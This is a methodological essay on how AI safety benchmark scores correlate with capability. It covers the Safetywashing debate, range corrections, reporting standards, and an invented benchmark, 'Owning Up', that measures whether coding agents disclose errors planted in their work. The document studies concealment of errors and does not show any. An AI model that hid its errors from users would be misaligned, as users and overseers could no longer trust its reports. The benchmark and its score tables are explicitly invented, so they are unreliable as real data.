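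### The exchange on the Alignment Forum

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, presented the Safetywashing results on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. They recommended working on safety problems with low or negative capabilities correlations, because the highly correlated ones will shrink in importance as models improve. The poster adamk is Adam Khoja, the third author of *Safetywashing*.

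Shashwat Goel, a reader who posts as shash42, doubted the method. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a paper on unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. Goel argued that the correlations reflect the history of AI progress more than the benchmarks themselves. More capable models came out later, when developers had more safety research to draw on, and that alone could produce a correlation. If developers start to remove dangerous knowledge from their models, benchmarks of weapons knowledge will begin to correlate positively with capability. Goel added that people could artificially lower a correlation by picking more models with safety interventions.

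Adding just a few models could greatly lower a benchmark's correlation with capability. Suppose a safety benchmark has a rank correlation of 0.80 with capability across 20 models. If its developers add four tiny models trained to refuse almost everything, which rank last on capability and first on safety, the correlation falls to about 0.05.

Khoja agreed that the correlations depend on the set of models and do not show a causal or intrinsic link. The researchers did not claim that a correlation would persist among more capable models or models with new safety techniques. Khoja called correlations "a practical starting point" for finding out which safety problems will persist with scale. Khoja thought the method made most sense within one class of models built with the same mix of training techniques, or even within one family. An earlier draft of the paper emphasized this more. Goel liked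 the idea of separating the classes.

The reply answers the objection to the measurement better than the objection to the advice. Predicting that correlated problems will shrink assumes that the correlation will persist in future models, which Khoja declined to claim. Restricting the analysis to one class of models would prevent the manipulation in the example above, because the four refusing models had different training, but it would still include the weak models within that class.

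*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* already contains a case like the one Goel predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, and the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers. Its score therefore cannot have exceeded 33.4%, not far above the 25% that guessing would earn, so a strong model scored almost as low as a very weak one. Across all 53 models, the group of benchmarks that includes WMDP still had a strong negative correlation with capability, but a few more models like this one could weaken it.

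Another reader, nostalgebraist, asked what the paper meant by "slope", which appeared unexplained in a diagram of the method. This reader suggested reporting either the correlation and how much safety scores vary across models, or only the slope, because developers can pass off capability gains as safety progress only if the safety score rises a lot with capability. Two benchmarks could both correlate at 0.9 with capability while scores rise by 40 points from the weakest model to the strongest on one and by 2 points on the other. Khoja replied that the researchers had not thought closely about whether slopes were better than correlations, and had used correlations mainly to have one standard measure for all benchmarks. Khoja also agreed that where scores barely vary, the effects of targeted safety work would usually stand out against the small gains from capability.

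### Correcting for a restricted range

The Case 2 formula is safest for predicting the correlation in a subset of models the analyst has already tested. It can also make correlations from two studies with different capability ranges comparable, if both studies used the same capability scale and covered similar models.

Correcting from a narrow population to a wider one is riskier, because the corrected estimate then covers models that nobody has tested. It also magnifies uncertainty. Suppose a correlation of 0.30 across 15 flagships has a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.70. Corrected to a population with three times the spread, the estimate rises to 0.69, but the interval widens to between −0.61 and 0.95, which still includes zero.

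Psychologists can sometimes check such a correction, as the Air Force and the Swedish driving authorities did by testing people they would normally have turned away. An analyst can likewise test some weaker models, which is usually cheap, but can't test models that don't exist yet. The correction assumes that the slope and the residual spread stay the same beyond the observed range, and new training methods could change both. Scores also stop at 100%, so a straight line must eventually fail. Anyone making a forecast should use the slope, state how far the forecast extends beyond the tested models, and check it when the next models come out.

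### What to report

These eight items would let a reader judge most correlations between benchmarks.

1. List every model, with its exact version, and the rule for choosing them. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a few convenient models produced the result, or whether someone chose them to produce it.
2. Give the range and standard deviation of capability. The same relationship gives a higher correlation in a wider population.
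3. Show a scatter plot with the developers marked. It reveals separate clusters, curves and isolated models that a coefficient hides.
4. Put the slope and residual spread next to the correlation. They show whether a change in the correlation reflects a different relationship or only a different range.
5. Give the results with and without models near chance. Their capability scores are mostly luck, and their safety scores may reflect inability.
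6. Repeat the analysis on subsets defined by an outside variable, such as release date, with confidence intervals. Sorting models by the scores under study distorts the correlation, and small subsets are too noisy to interpret without intervals.
7. Leave out each developer in turn. Models from one developer share data and methods, so they are not independent evidence.
8. Give the dates of testing. The set of current models changes within months, and developers can update a model without changing its name.

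### The standard applied to an invented benchmark

Owning Up is an invented benchmark of 200 coding tasks, each with an error planted in the agent's work. The score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent tells the user about the error. The testers measured capability with an exam of 400 four-option questions. They tested four models from each of four developers: the most widely used model released in 2024, the most widely used released in 2025, and both models released in 2026. They ran all the tests between 9 and 20 November 2026. Each cell shows the exam score followed by the Owning Up score, both in percent.

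| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, first | 2026, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 26, 22 | 58, 50 | 74, 58 | 86, 66 |
| Birch | 28, 18 | 54, 54 | 70, 44 | 82, 50 |
| Cedar | 42, 38 | 62, 62 | 78, 68 | 90, 60 |
| Elm | 24, 26 | 50, 40 | 66, 56 | 78, 52 |

Exam scores range from 24% to 90%. On a scatter plot, the 2024 models from Ash, Birch and Elm are isolated in the bottom left corner, and the rest are loosely scattered along a slight upward trend. Those three models score within two standard errors of chance on the exam.

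| Models | Number | Standard deviation of exam scores | Correlation (95% interval) | Expected from range alone | Slope | Residual spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 20.9 | 0.87 (0.67 to 0.96) | – | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Without the three near chance | 13 | 14.1 | 0.65 (0.16 to 0.89) | 0.77 | 0.42 | 6.8 |
| Released in 2026 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.43 (−0.40 to 0.87) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 6.8 |

The expected figure for the 2026 models assumes that release date is related to safety only through capability. The intervals treat the models as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

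Leaving out one developer at a time gives correlations between 0.82 (without Ash) and 0.92 (without Birch). This does not rule out inflation from weak models, because three of the four developers supplied a near-chance model and at least two of those models remain each time. Among the 2026 models, the range is 0.32 to 0.50.

The testers' full report supports a more limited conclusion than the rank correlation of 0.77, which on its own might have led readers to think that Owning Up mostly measures capability. The line through the other 13 models predicts that the three near-chance models would admit about 36% of errors, but they admitted 22%. If the testers find in the logs that these three models usually failed to notice the error, their low scores would reflect inability more than concealment, and would make the overall slope steeper than it should be. With only 13 models, though, the slope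 of 0.42 has an interval from 0.10 to 0.74, so a single line with a slope of 0.62 could still fit all the models.

For the funder, the slope of 0.42 means that ten more points on the exam go with about four more points on Owning Up. Extending that line to a perfect exam score gives 67%, with a prediction interval from 47% to 86%, so better models would probably still leave many errors unreported. The prediction interval holds only if the line continues at higher exam scores. We can't confirm that from the eight newest models, because the interval for their slope runs from −0.48 to 1.34.

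The company choosing a model can learn more from the individual scores. With 200 tasks, a difference between two models is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is about 10 points or more. Cedar's first 2026 model, at 68%, is clearly ahead of both of Birch's, at 44% and 50%, although one of Birch's models scored higher on the exam. Elm's two 2026 models, at 56% and 52%, are too close to rank on this benchmark.

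An abstract could report the main result in one sentence: "Across 16 models tested in November 2026, scores correlated with capability at 0.87, but the correlation was 0.65 without three models near chance and 0.43 (−0.40 to 0.87) among the eight models released that year."

### What published work already does

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* comes closest to this standard. Besides resampling whole families and splitting the models by release date, it lists every model with its developer and, where known, its size, and it states a criterion for whether each of its nine main results holds. All nine still hold when a different AI model grades four of the benchmarks. The paper uses rank correlations, so it doesn't report slopes or residual spreads.

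Other studies cover some of the remaining items. *Safetywashing* lists every model's capabilities score, and BenchBench reports agreement for several ranges of models. Wang and colleagues leave out one developer at a time and ask researchers to specify the populations and dates their claims apply to. Sha and Zhao propose a measure of redundancy and advise benchmark maintainers to recompute it every quarter as new models arrive.

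General evaluation guidelines mostly cover how to build benchmarks and run models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others on similar subjects, but only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review also warns that complicated instructions can disproportionately lower weaker models' scores, and recommends testing format-following separately and allowing retries. That would help with the fifth item above, since it separates wrong answers from badly formatted ones.

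Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting which model a study tested and how. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of testing, and among those on reasoning models, 21.2% said whether reasoning was on or off. A model can score very differently in the two settings, so a scatter plot that mixes them may show the same model at two levels of capability.

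*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published scores and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed to reproduce the score was missing. Where more than one organization had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Differences of that size matter little when scores range from 25% to 90%, but they could change the ranking of flagship models with similar scores. Analysts who study a narrow range of models therefore have more reason to run every model themselves.

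*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) asks evaluators to publish results for each question instead of only totals. Readers could then see which models were guessing, estimate measurement error and redo the analysis on a different population of models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* releases such data and suggests that developers of a new benchmark run it on some of the same models. They would need far fewer new runs to assemble a wide population, because the comparison scores already exist. They would still have to add the newest models and test them on the older benchmarks.
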